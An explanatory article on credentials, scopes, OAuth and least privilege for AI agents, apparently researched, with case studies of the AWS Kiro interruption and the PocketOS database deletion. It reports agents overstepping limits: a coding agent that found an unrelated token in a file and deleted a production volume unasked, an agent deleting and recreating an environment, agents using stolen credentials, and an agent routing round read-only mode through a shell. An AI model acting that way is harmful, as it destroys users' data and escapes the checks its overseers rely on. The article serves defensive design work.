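# Accounts and credentials for AI systems: how they set permissions and limit damage

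## Accounts, credentials and permissions

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions through tools. It may search a company's files, send email, change a program's code or delete a database. Most of these actions take place on services run by someone else, which admit an agent the same way they admit any other caller. The service keeps an account for each party it recognises and attaches permissions to that account. Each permission allows one operation on one resource, such as reading a particular code repository. The caller presents a credential (a password, key, certificate or token) to prove that it may act for the account. A principal is any party, whether a person, program or agent, that a service can recognise and grant permissions to.

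Much of this vocabulary is fifty years old. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines a principal as the entity that receives authorizations, and "thus the unit of accountability in a computer system". Both parts of the definition matter for agents, because the account determines which requests go through and is the name people find in the log when they check who made them.

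*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) points out that designers made these controls for people and conventional software. Agents now work under the same controls. The controls don't measure what a model was trying to do, so a delete command with a valid credential goes through whether it comes from a careful engineer, a mistaken agent or a thief.

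### The path of a request

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to summarise the open issues of one repository on GitHub, a site where developers store code. (Issues are the bug reports and requests that people post there. Parkinson and colleagues use the same task as their running example.) The request travels like this:

1. The assistant's software passes the instruction to the language model, together with a list of tools that the model may call.
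2. The model writes out a tool call: the name of a tool that lists issues, and the name of the repository. The model has no connection to GitHub. It produces text, and ordinary code acts on the text. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, call the component that breaks a task into steps the planner and the component that executes them the actor; in a simple agent one model does both jobs.
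3. The assistant's software sends the call to a tool server, a program that offers tools to an agent and calls the underlying service for it.
4. The tool server turns the call into a web request and attaches a credential from its own settings. Here the credential is a personal access token, a string that a GitHub user generates to stand in for a password.
5. GitHub looks up the token and finds the account behind it. It checks that the token is still valid, and that both the account and the token permit reading issues in that repository. If they do, GitHub returns the issues and the model writes its summary.

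By step 5, the request to GitHub contains an operation, a resource and a token, but not the user's instruction. If the model had decided, for whatever reason, to close every issue in the repository, the request would have carried the same token, and GitHub would have checked it against the same account.

Many agent products let the user switch off certain tools or require confirmation before the agent changes anything. These checks run in software on the agent's side, in steps 2 to 4. They restrict the agent only if the credential lacks the forbidden permission or the agent has no other route to the service.

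Suppose the user puts the tool server into read-only mode but leaves it a token that can write. Suppose also that the agent can run commands on the user's computer, where the token sits in a settings file. The agent can read the file and use the token to send GitHub a write request in a single line, and GitHub will accept it. Read-only mode is still on, but it doesn't block the request because the request doesn't go through the tool server.

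In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of defences, Zhou and Zhang (2026) also distinguish the tools an agent can invoke from the operations it is authorized to perform. They add that checks inside an agent's framework may miss routes that a control on processes or network traffic would cover. Some of the designs they review close the other route by leaving the credential with an intermediary, so that the agent never holds it. People also click through confirmation prompts. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of the prompts from its coding agent. Such settings are still useful because they catch ordinary mistakes on the ordinary route, where presumably most mistakes happen.

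### Who is calling, and what they may do

The check in step 5 consists of authentication, which establishes who is calling, and authorization, which determines what that principal may do. The two are easy to confuse because a single token usually serves both purposes, but they fail separately. An expired token fails authentication, while a valid token from an account with no access to the repository fails authorization.

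Authentication for an agent should cover both its software and its human user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, distinguishes authenticating the software from authenticating the user and capturing the user's intention to delegate. Delegation means that one principal gives another the right to act for it, within stated limits. GitHub can use a personal access token to identify the person who generated it, but not the program that sent it.

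On the authorization side, handing out permissions one at a time is laborious, so services bundle them into roles. GitHub's roles for a repository run from Read through Triage, Write and Maintain up to Admin. A role belongs to the account. A scope belongs to the credential: it is the limit written into it, covering which operations, on which resources, and for how long. A request has to pass both. As GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, the site's current documentation, explains, a token can do what its owner can do, less whatever its scope leaves out. A token whose scope includes administering an organisation confers no such power if its owner isn't an administrator. For a credential $c$, then,

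$$P(c) = A(c) \cap S(c),$$

where $A(c)$ is the set of permissions that the account holds, $S(c)$ is the set that the credential's scope allows, and $P(c)$ is what the credential can really do.

People tend to neglect $S(c)$, and older credentials gave them little control over it. When GitHub (2022) announced a replacement for its original tokens, it acknowledged that these "classic" tokens can access every repository and organisation their owner can access, and may never expire. The newer fine-grained tokens let the owner choose particular repositories and permissions. For the summary of issues, the user could create a token that only allows reading issues in one repository and, like every fine-grained token, reading public repositories.

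GitHub recommends fine-grained tokens over the broader classic ones, but its documentation lists jobs that only a classic token can do, such as contributing to a public project the user isn't a member of or working across several organisations at once. Someone who needs to do either, even occasionally, has a reason to keep a classic token, and once that token is in the tool server's settings, the agent has it for every task.

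A credential's scope includes how long it lasts as well as what it can access. A static key stays valid until somebody revokes (cancels) it, while a short-lived token expires automatically, often within an hour. GitHub's fine-grained tokens can have an expiry date or last indefinitely, unless an organisation sets a maximum lifetime. A program registered as a GitHub App can obtain tokens that expire after one hour and cover only named repositories and permissions.

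All these GitHub tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them without further proof of identity. The documentation's warning to treat them like passwords is right, because a copied token works as well as the original.

### OAuth

Before there was a standard way to delegate access, an application that needed someone's data asked for that person's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), which specifies the protocol that replaced this practice, lists its problems. The application had to store the password, typically in plain text. It gained far more access than it needed, and the owner couldn't limit that access to part of the data or to a period of time. The owner could cut off one application only by changing the password, which cut off all the others too. A break-in at any one of the applications exposed everything the password protected.

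OAuth gives the application a credential of its own. It involves four roles. The resource owner is the user, and the client is the application that wants access. The resource server holds the data, and the authorization server issues tokens for it (one system may play both of these parts). An agent that calls an outside service is a client in this sense, as South observes, however clever the model inside it. In the usual arrangement the steps are these:

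1. The client sends the user's browser to the authorization server, with a request for a certain scope, such as reading issues.
2. The user logs in at the authorization server. The client never handles the password.
3. The authorization server displays what the client has asked for, and the user agrees or refuses. This is consent.
4. If the user agrees, the authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a code. The client presents the code to the authorization server, proves its own identity, and receives an access token, a string that stands for a particular scope and lifetime.
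5. The client attaches the access token to each request. The resource server validates the token and answers.
6. When the access token expires, the resource server rejects it. The client may also hold a refresh token, which it sends only to the authorization server and exchanges for a new access token of the same or narrower scope. The user need not be there.

Step 3 happens once, but step 5 may happen thousands of times. In step 3 the user agrees to a scope, which is much vaguer than a task. This hardly matters in Hardt's example of a printing service that fetches a customer's photographs, because programmers decided in advance what the service would do with them. An agent decides what to do after the user has agreed, while it works. According to South, part of the difficulty is the form of the instruction, because a click on a button is a clear, auditable grant of intent, whereas an agent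 may have to work out how much the user meant to delegate from a forwarded email thread or a scanned invoice.

A refresh token can extend an agent's access beyond the short lifetime of its access tokens. If an agent uses one-hour access tokens but keeps a refresh token for months, its access lasts for months. A thief who copies only the access token can use it for up to an hour, but one who also copies the refresh token, and can provide any proof of client identity the authorization server requires, can keep getting new access tokens until somebody revokes the grant.

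Each OAuth grant covers one link in the chain. A user may carefully consent to let the agent call the tool server, but the tool server must then authenticate to GitHub separately. If it uses a broad static key to do so, a narrow token on the first link does little good. South reported in October 2025 that the Model Context Protocol, the most widely adopted standard for connecting agents to tool servers, did not yet fully standardise this second link, and that developers often built their own solution.

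### Whose account the agent uses

Somebody has to choose the account behind the credential, and there are three possibilities.

An agent can borrow a person's account, as when a user pastes a personal access token into a tool server's settings or runs an agent on a laptop where they are already logged in to everything. The main appeal is that this takes no administrative work. The agent can then do at most what that person can do, which for a senior engineer may be nearly everything, and the log shows its actions under the engineer's name. South complains that agents often act "indistinguishably from users" and wants them to prove a delegated scope while remaining identifiable as separate from the person they represent. OAuth can help because the authorization server has a record of which client it issued a token to, but only if the service records the client along with the user.

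The agent can instead share a service account, which an organisation creates for programs and which several scripts, teams or agents use. Saltzer and Schroeder called a principal that several individuals may use a "protection group". A shared account needs enough permissions for the most demanding program that relies on it, so every other program has more than it needs. The log shows which account acted, but not which of its users. Revoking access is awkward, as Hardt described for passwords, because an administrator who wants to stop one misbehaving agent has to change the credential for every user of the account, and people put off doing that.

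The third option is to give the agent its own account. Parkinson and colleagues report that industry guidance recommends this, treating each agent as a principal with a dedicated identity and a specific scope. An administrator can then set the agent's permissions independently of any person's, read its actions separately in the log, and shut it off without affecting anyone else. OAuth also supports this by letting a client obtain a token on its own behalf, with no user involved. The agent may not need a stored secret if it has a workload identity, which is an identity issued to running software and verified with short-lived credentials.

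However, a separate account doesn't by itself narrow an agent's permissions. An agent with its own administrator account can do as much harm as one that borrows a human administrator's. It can also still become a confused deputy, a program that someone else manipulates into misusing its legitimate authority. And many agents don't fit a single arrangement, because the same agent may sometimes work independently and sometimes on a particular user's behalf.

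### Effective authority

An agent's account tells an administrator what the agent should be able to do. What it can do is often more, because agents read files, and files contain credentials. Parkinson and colleagues define the effective authority of an agent at a given time as every pair of operation and resource that it can bring about, directly or through a credential or tool server within its reach. Written as a formula,

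$$E_t = \bigcup_{c \in R_t} P_t(c).$$

$P_t(c)$ is what credential $c$ permits at time $t$, and it is empty if $c$ has expired or been revoked. $R_t$ is the set of credentials within the agent's reach. It starts with the credentials that the agent holds or can read at the outset. Each round then adds every credential that the agent can read by using those already in the set, until a round adds nothing. A credential that stays inside a tool server, where the agent can't read it, also belongs in $R_t$, but it counts only for the operations that the server's tools will perform.

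In a hypothetical case, a company gives an agent token A to summarise the issues in one private repository. Years ago, a developer left key B in a deployment script in that repository. Key B opens storage containing an old settings file with password C.

| Credential | Where it is | What it permits | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: GitHub token | The agent's settings | Read issues and read code in one repository | 7 days |
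| B: storage key | A script in that repository | Read, write and delete in the backup store | None |
| C: database password | A file in the backup store | Read, write and delete in the customer database | None |

In the company's records, the agent has two permissions, both for reading. The first round gives only A. The agent can use A to read the script, so the second round adds B. It can use B to read the settings file, so the third round adds C. The agent's effective authority is 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 permissions, including permission to delete the customer database and the backups the company would use to restore it.

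Any one of three changes would reduce the agent's effective authority below eight permissions. The first is to remove token A's permission to read code, which the task never needed. The agent then can't open the script and has only one permission, assuming nobody has pasted a key into an issue, which does happen. The second is to have the deployment script fetch a fresh one-hour credential whenever it runs. The repository then contains no key, and the agent has two permissions. The third is to restrict B to writing, if the script only writes new backups. The agent still reaches B but can't read the file that contains C, so it has three permissions. This change is the weakest because the agent could still overwrite backups.

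Nobody can compute $E_t$ with confidence, because that would take a complete list of every secret in every file the agent can open, and companies don't have one. Parkinson and colleagues propose a central issuer that hands out credentials and keeps count, but they acknowledge that it can measure only the authority it issued, and that tokens retained by tool servers and stray credentials inside tools widen the gap between that authority and what the agent can cause. They call sound accounting for authority a research question in itself. Permission to write code needs particular scrutiny, since a build system that runs the agent's code may give that code credentials the agent could never have read.

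### Least privilege

Least privilege is the rule that a principal should hold only the permissions its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) list it among eight design principles for protection and require every program and every user to operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (reprinted in Levchenko 2017). They first say that the rule limits the damage from an accident or error, then add that it leaves fewer programs to audit after misuse.

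Common practice can fall far short of the rule. According to Parkinson and colleagues, an agent that connects to GitHub's tool server with a classic token of the broad "repo" scope can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. Summarising the issues of one repository takes two read-only tools. In their example, the user has access to 50 repositories. The classic token then allows very roughly 2,000 combinations of tool and repository (some tools don't act on a repository at all), compared with the two that the task needs.

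A scope limits this access in three ways. One is to restrict operations, which limits the kinds of harm possible. With a read-only token, an agent that misunderstands its instructions can't close or delete anything, and neither can an intruder who steals the token. Either could still read the repository, which is harmful if it contains trade secrets.

Restricting which resources a credential can access limits how far harm can spread. An agent with a token for one repository may damage that repository, but a mistyped name or a malicious instruction in an issue won't give it access to the user's other private repositories.

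Limiting a credential's lifetime protects against some risks more than others. A faulty agent usually does its damage during the task, when its credential must be valid, so early expiry does little to stop it. Expiry helps much more when someone steals a token weeks after the task, or when an agent finds a forgotten key in an old script.

These limits apply whatever the cause of a harmful request. GitHub refuses a delete request made with a read-only token whether the model misread the user, a stranger's text misled the model or a thief has the token, and nobody has to identify the cause first. But limiting authority only limits exposure, and some harm needs very little exposure. Parkinson and colleagues note that a disclosure can happen in seconds, well within any practical credential lifetime. They would forbid any authority whose misuse can't be undone, or require a person to approve each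 use.

The rule of least privilege has been standard for half a century, but organisations still mostly don't follow it. Parkinson and colleagues cite an analysis in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows, which are automated jobs that run on a repository, had more privilege than they needed. They cite another in which the identities in one vendor's survey of cloud systems used 1% of their permissions. Unused permissions usually cause no trouble, so people have little reason to remove them. The rule is harder to apply to general-purpose agents than to fixed workflows because an agent's task keeps changing. A user who asks for a summary of issues may ask an hour later for a repair to a failing build, which requires writing code. A token that covers both tasks lets the agent rewrite code even while it is reading issues, but a token limited to the first task would block the repair.

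## An agent using an engineer's account: the AWS interruption of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, a tool that customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, use to track their spending stopped working in one region of mainland China. The tool is called AWS Cost Explorer. An Amazon engineer with broader permissions than the company expected had been using Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. Some Amazon employees blame the agent for the interruption, while Amazon blames the way people had set up the permissions.

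### The two accounts

The Financial Times published the employees' version in February 2026. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers let Kiro make certain changes. The agent determined that it needed to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026) adds that two people must normally approve a change before Kiro can push it. In this case the agent had its operator's permissions, which were broader than they should have been because of a human error.

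Amazon replied that user error, not AI, caused the interruption. It said a role had been given the wrong access controls, which could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or manual action, and it told reporters that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence. It also said that the disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer inquired about it.

Amazon confirmed the interruption to Reuters and accepts that an AI tool was involved and that the engineer had too much access. The company calls the event brief but does not say in its statement how long it lasted or whether Kiro deleted the environment.

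Amazon and the employees who spoke to the Financial Times disagree about the cause and about a second event. The employees said that Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI tools, had played a part in a separate outage. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but according to The Verge, it also said that the second incident didn't affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements could be true if the failed system was one that only Amazon's staff use.

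An outsider can't settle the dispute. The employees are anonymous, Amazon sells Kiro and so has a reason to defend it, and the company's postmortem, which The Decoder mentions, is internal. But if Kiro did delete the environment, its credential must have allowed it to.

### How the second approval dropped out

Two checks might have stopped a deletion. By default, Kiro asks its user before taking any action, although Amazon told CRN that users configure which actions it can take (*AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*). Amazon's engineers also had a rule that two people must approve a change. Neither check is part of the credential, so the credential doesn't show AWS whether a colleague has looked at the change.

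A two-person rule is reliable only if permissions enforce it. If only a release system can change a live service, and only after two approvals, the rule holds for anyone using an engineer's account, including an agent. But if the engineer's role can change the service directly, the rule is only a custom, which engineers follow because they know about it and would have to answer to colleagues for ignoring it. An agent using that role gets the same direct access without knowing the rule or having to answer to anyone for breaking it.

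The number of people who must agree to a deletion then falls. The rule requires two, but an engineer with direct access can act alone. One person must still agree if the engineer works through an agent and reads each request before approving it, which users often don't do. If the engineer lets the agent proceed without asking, nobody has to agree. According to The Decoder, a senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening. That suggests nobody had to agree to the deletion, though Amazon didn't explain in its statement how the change got past review.

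### Could any developer tool have done it?

Amazon is right about authorization. AWS would have allowed the same deletion by a script or an engineer with the same role, and would have blocked them too if the role had lacked permission to delete. Ordinary software can also do worse damage. Engadget reports that a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 disrupted Alexa, Snapchat and Venmo, and that Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software.

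Another tool could also have deleted the environment, but that doesn't mean it was equally likely to. AWS explains how agents differ in a customer guide, *Secure AI agent access patterns to AWS resources using Model Context Protocol*. Developers' credentials often carry broad permissions because companies rely on the developer to judge what to delete and when. An agent with the same credentials works without that judgment and can make thousands of requests in seconds. A reviewer can find every request an ordinary program might make by reading its code, but can't do this for an agent, which chooses its requests as it works. AWS therefore tells customers to assume that an agent may use any permission it has.

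Even if agents were as careful as people, they would make mistakes more often because they work faster. Suppose that one request in 100,000 is a mistaken deletion, for both engineers and agents. An engineer who makes 20 requests a day will delete something by mistake about once every 14 years, while an agent that makes 2,000 a day will do so about once every 50 days. An unneeded permission that was a tolerable risk for the engineer is therefore too risky for the agent.

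The deletion required both the surplus permission and, according to the employees, the agent's decision to delete, so Amazon's phrase "user error, not AI error" presents a false choice. Amazon does name the cause that is easier to fix, because an administrator can remove a permission in minutes but nobody can guarantee what a model will choose to do.

### Narrowing a role for one session

AWS manages permissions through a system called Identity and Access Management (IAM). A role in IAM is an identity with its own permissions that a person or program takes on for a limited time. It does the job of an account in the sense used so far. (AWS itself uses "account" for a container that holds a customer's resources.) An engineer who wants to give an agent less than the full role can do it like this:

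1. The engineer's software asks AWS to let it assume the role. With the request it sends a session policy, which is a list of what this one session may do, and a duration, such as an hour.
2. AWS checks that the role accepts this caller, and returns temporary credentials.
3. The agent uses the temporary credentials for its requests.
4. AWS checks each request against the role's own policy and the session policy. It also checks the permission boundary, if there is one. This is a maximum that a security team sets for the role.

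The temporary credentials can do only what all of these allow. If $R$ is the set of permissions in the role's policy, $B$ the boundary and $S$ the session policy, then

$$P = R \cap B \cap S.$$

This is the earlier rule for accounts and scopes, with $R \cap B$ as the account's permissions and $S$ as the credential's scope. AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* states that a session policy can't add permissions to the role. The permissions the caller had before assuming the role don't apply during the session either.

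In a hypothetical case, an engineer who looks after a billing service shares a role with an agent. A session policy applies only when the agent uses the role.

| Operation | Role's policy | Boundary | Session policy | Engineer | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the environment's settings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deploy a new version | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delete the environment | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
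| Give other people access | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Read customers' invoices | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The engineer can perform three operations, and the agent can perform two. The boundary stops both from giving other people access, although the role's policy and the session policy would allow it. Neither can read invoices, because the role never had that permission.

If the agent now tries to delete and recreate the environment, AWS blocks the deletion and the service keeps running. The agent has to find another solution or report back. If deletion is the right repair, the engineer can make that decision and delete the environment.

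Without the delete permission, the agent can still cause an outage by deploying a broken version. In AWS's example, a session may read and write files in a storage bucket but not delete them. The session can still destroy a file's contents by writing another file under the same name, unless the bucket keeps old versions.

The intersection rule also has an exception involving resources that have their own policies, such as storage buckets. AWS warns that for some kinds of principal, a permission in such a policy can take effect even if the boundary or the session policy leaves it out. An explicit denial overrides any permission, according to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*. A session policy that explicitly denies deletion is therefore safer than one that doesn't mention it.

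None of this helps if the agent can also find the engineer's ordinary credentials on the laptop and use the role without the session policy. Its effective authority is then the engineer's three operations, not two. Since June 2026, AWS (2026) has also let agents that use its own tool server pick a different profile, meaning a different account or role, for each command. Developers no longer have to restart their session to switch profiles, but the agent's effective authority then covers every profile available to it, so a read-only profile for one task gives little protection if the agent can also pick an administrator's profile.

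According to AWS's guide, the user of a coding assistant such as Kiro can choose which role it works under but can't make it attach a session policy to each request. The engineer could obtain a narrow session beforehand and start the assistant with only those credentials, but would have to remember to do so. AWS recommends that companies create narrower roles for agents and set boundaries on those roles. A boundary on the engineer's own role is a poor substitute, because it would also stop the engineer from deleting anything.

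### Telling the agent's requests from the engineer's

AWS now lets administrators treat some agent requests differently even when the agent shares a role with a person. It announced the feature in a March 2026 post, *Understanding IAM for Managed AWS MCP Servers* (MCP stands for Model Context Protocol). When a request comes through a tool server that AWS runs, the server adds two labels. `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` marks the request as having come through such a server, and `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` names the server. Callers can't forge the labels, because AWS adds them. An administrator can then write a policy that denies any deletion request carrying the first label. The engineer can still delete a file directly, but an agent that asks the tool server to delete it is refused.

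A company that runs its own tool server has to add similar tags itself when the server assumes a role, and has to trust that nobody has altered the server's code.

Only requests sent through these servers carry the label. If the agent runs a command in a shell, the request goes straight to AWS with the engineer's credentials and no label, so the policy doesn't block it. AWS acknowledges this gap in its guide, and a tool server in read-only mode has the same one. The feature would have helped in December only if Kiro's request had gone through a server that labels requests, whereas limits on the role itself apply however a request is sent.

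If only agents use a role, an administrator can close the gap by reversing the policy so that it allows operations only when the label is present. A shell command then fails because it has no label. On a role shared with an engineer, the same policy would also block the engineer.

Agents can also sign in to AWS's tool server through OAuth, which by default gives them the same permissions as their user. OAuth also lets an administrator stop one agent quickly, by writing a policy that immediately refuses every request from its sign-in session. Revoking the agent's refresh token is slower, because any existing access token remains valid for up to an hour.

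In December 2026, AWS announced IAM for Agents, which is meant to give agents their own identity instead of a human employee's permissions, according to inside-it.ch's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen*.

### The peer review that Amazon added

After the interruption, Amazon added safeguards including "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the live systems that customers use. The rule brings back a check by a second person, who may notice that a role is too broad before anyone uses it. It fits Amazon's account of the cause, and it is useful whether the engineer works by hand, with a script or through an agent.

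How much the review changes depends on what the reviewer approves. Amazon's wording suggests that the reviewer approves access, not each change. In that case, the reviewer sees that an engineer wants to work on a live service and approves before the agent has chosen what to do. Once the engineer has access, an agent using the same role has it too, including any permission to delete. Reviewing every change would show the reviewer the deletion itself, but would also take up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

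AWS's systems also have to withhold the permission until the second person agrees, or the engineer could skip the new review. According to the employees, Kiro already needed two sign-offs, but the engineer's permissions let the change go ahead without them.

The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* describes a March 2026 Financial Times report of a similar rule elsewhere in the company. After outages on Amazon's shopping site, junior and mid-level engineers reportedly needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement and that AWS wasn't involved in those outages. It also said that only one of the incidents involved AI. Fortune later reported Amazon's explanation that its systems had let one engineering team's mistake spread further than it should have, which supports narrower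 permissions for both engineers and AI systems.

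## A token left in a file: the PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small American company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, an AI coding agent deleted its production database, the live one that those firms depend on. In the AWS case, an engineer had let the agent work under the engineer's own role, but nobody at PocketOS gave this agent the credential it used, which was a token it found in a file.

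### The deletion

Jer Crane, the company's founder, posted an account the next day. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was Cursor, a widely used coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers try out changes before customers see them. Then:

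1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch.
2. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a unit of storage) at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's services. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a Railway token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which customers reach a service.
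4. It sent Railway a single request with the token, the command `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier.
5. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database.

This took nine seconds, and Railway's software didn't ask for confirmation.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken a rule against destructive commands. The reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of what led to the request, because a model composes such an explanation afterwards from the conversation. The rule the agent quoted was about git, the program that tracks versions of code, and didn't literally cover a deletion at Railway. A better rule might have helped, but Railway's software would not have received it. Crane concludes that instructions to a model are only advice,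 and that the limits belong in the token and in the service that receives it.

Another Railway customer had lost production data to the same command eleven days earlier. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) describes deleting the wrong volume when two were in conflict. A Railway employee replied that `volumeDelete` deletes a volume immediately and permanently, whereas a volume deleted from Railway's dashboard (its website for customers) can be restored for 48 hours.

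### Backups and recovery

Railway stored a volume's backups with the volume, so PocketOS lost access to both at once. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all backups, and Railway's *Backups* still listed this caveat in November 2026. PocketOS restored its service from the latest copy it could use, which was three months old. Crane spent Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails as drivers arrived to collect their cars.

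More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. By Crane's account, his customers were working again by then, with large gaps in their records. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated summary, instead describes those 30 hours as an outage.

Railway had another copy because it keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not customers set up their own, as Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* on the company's blog. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that Railway's chief executive restored the data within an hour on Sunday evening. Abdelwahab says PocketOS got all of it back, while The Deep Dive says three months of records stayed missing. The accounts probably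 differ because of Crane's Saturday post, which he wrote before the recovery. He later reported that Railway had recovered the data.

Customers couldn't count on such a rescue. The employee who replied to antjanlaban offered no recovery and didn't mention disaster backups.

### Was every token "effectively root"?

Root is the administrator account on many computers, which can do anything. Crane wrote that every Railway token is "effectively root", because Railway doesn't limit tokens by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that Railway has four levels of access, and that the agent had found a token with the widest. Railway's *Public API* describes them:

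- An account token can do anything its owner can do, in every workspace the owner belongs to. (A workspace is a team's shared area.)
- A workspace token covers one workspace.
- A project token covers one environment of one project, such as staging.
- An OAuth token, meant for outside applications, has whatever permissions the user agreed to.

Crane was therefore wrong about resources and environments. He was close to right about operations. Leaving lifetime aside, the scope of a credential $c$ combines a set of operations with a set of resources:

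$$S(c) = \mathrm{Ops}(c) \times \mathrm{Res}(c).$$

A token $c$ can delete volume $v$ only if $\mathrm{Ops}(c)$ includes deletion, $\mathrm{Res}(c)$ includes $v$, and the account behind the token also has permission to delete $v$. Railway's account, workspace and project tokens differ in the resources they cover, $\mathrm{Res}(c)$, but the documentation describes no way for the customer to choose which operations a token allows, $\mathrm{Ops}(c)$.

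Limiting which resources a token can reach works well when the task and what needs protecting are in different places. For example, a token limited to staging can't harm production. But companies mostly attach custom domains to the live service, so Crane's token presumably had to work in production, where the database also was. Railway would have had to limit which operations the token could perform in order to allow the domain changes but block the deletion.

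Whether a project token, the narrowest token Railway's dashboard offers, would have helped therefore depends on what it can do to a volume. The best evidence is 0xsikipon's post *Project Token Can’t Rename Volumes*, which reports that project tokens can create, update and delete volumes but can't rename them. This is one user's post, and Railway hadn't replied. An older post, 92a's *Unable to Generate API Token with Deployment Permissions*, reports that project tokens couldn't start deployments or change settings, so their permissions may have gaps or may have changed. Still, 0xsikipon was automating work on volumes and had no obvious reason to claim falsely that the tokens could delete them. If 0xsikipon is right, no token from the dashboard could be limited to domain changes.

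Railway's OAuth tokens come closest to limiting which operations a token can perform. Railway's *Scopes & User Consent* lists viewer, member and admin roles, which apply only to the workspaces or projects that the user selects. A Railway employee, replying to brezzy1337's *API token cannot perform serviceDelete mutation despite personal token with broad capability*, explained that an OAuth token needs an admin scope to delete a service and that personal tokens bypass this check. According to Railway's *Project Members*, a project's editors also can't take destructive actions such as deleting services, but the document doesn't mention volumes.

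| Token | Could it change production domains? | Would it have stopped the deletion? |
|---|---|---|
| Account token (the one the agent found) | Yes | No |
| Workspace token | Yes, in its own workspace | Only if production was in another workspace |
| Project token for staging | No | Yes, according to the documentation |
| Project token for production | Unclear | Probably not |
| OAuth token, viewer role | No | Yes |
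| OAuth token, member role | Probably | Probably |
| OAuth token, admin role | Yes | No |
| Token for domain changes only (not on offer) | Yes | Yes |

For the staging row, the agent's request named a volume but no environment, so Railway's software would have had to look up the volume's environment before it could refuse. 0xsikipon blames the failure to rename volumes on the same missing detail.

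Abdelwahab writes that the right scope existed but that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make it obvious. A member-level OAuth token might have been the right one, but Railway designed OAuth for outside applications, and a founder who wants to run a domain command from a terminal is unlikely to build an application to do it. Other hosts do offer permissions for individual operations. DigitalOcean (2024) introduced tokens that can be limited to, for example, updating firewalls. Northflank's *Delete volume backup* lists a separate permission for deleting a volume backup. Railway's documentation still listed the same token types in late November 2026, seven months after the deletion.

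### Secrets on developers' machines

Railway's customers discussed the incident on its forum in sungkhum's thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* Some asked for tokens with narrower scopes, but one thought customers would be fine as long as they didn't leave a production key in a random file. Keeping production keys out of random files is sound advice, but many developers don't follow it.

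GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets (passwords, keys and other credentials), scans code published on GitHub. Its *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* counts 28.65 million new secrets in public code changes in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Over 64% of the secrets that the company had confirmed as working in 2022 still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian also found 24,008 different secrets in settings files for Model Context Protocol tool servers, and 2,117 of these worked when it found them. It partly blames official setup guides that tell users to paste a key into the file.

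Coding agents leak secrets too. In 2025, 3.2% of the public code changes that Anthropic's Claude Code helped write exposed a credential, compared with 1.5% of all changes. By December, Claude Code's rate had fallen to about the human rate.

The PocketOS agent found its token in the company's own files, which are harder to scan than public code. Better evidence about private machines comes from an attack called Shai-Hulud 2. Malicious code hidden in shared software packages collected secrets from the computers that installed them. GitGuardian analysed data from 6,943 of these computers and found 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. The computers weren't a random sample, and 59% of them were automated build machines, so a typical laptop may hold more or fewer secrets. On average, each working secret was in about eight places on the same machine. Deleting Crane's token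 from one file might therefore have left copies for the agent to find, but revoking it would have made every copy useless.

Agents also use credentials from other people's systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents used stolen credentials when they broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

### Keeping credentials out of an agent's reach

GitGuardian advises developers to move secrets out of settings files and into environment variables, and to have a secrets manager supply them. Environment variables are values that the operating system passes to a running program. Moving a key there keeps it from being published along with the code, but offers little protection against an agent that can run commands, since the agent can usually print the variables. A commentary in SC Media lists keys in environment variables among the shortcuts that security professionals would call problematic.

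A credential broker keeps the secret away from the agent altogether. For PocketOS's domains it could work like this:

1. An administrator gives the Railway token to the broker, a program on a machine that the agent can't read.
2. The agent asks the broker to add a certain domain to a certain service. The request contains no Railway token.
3. The broker checks the request against a list that allows only adding and removing domains.
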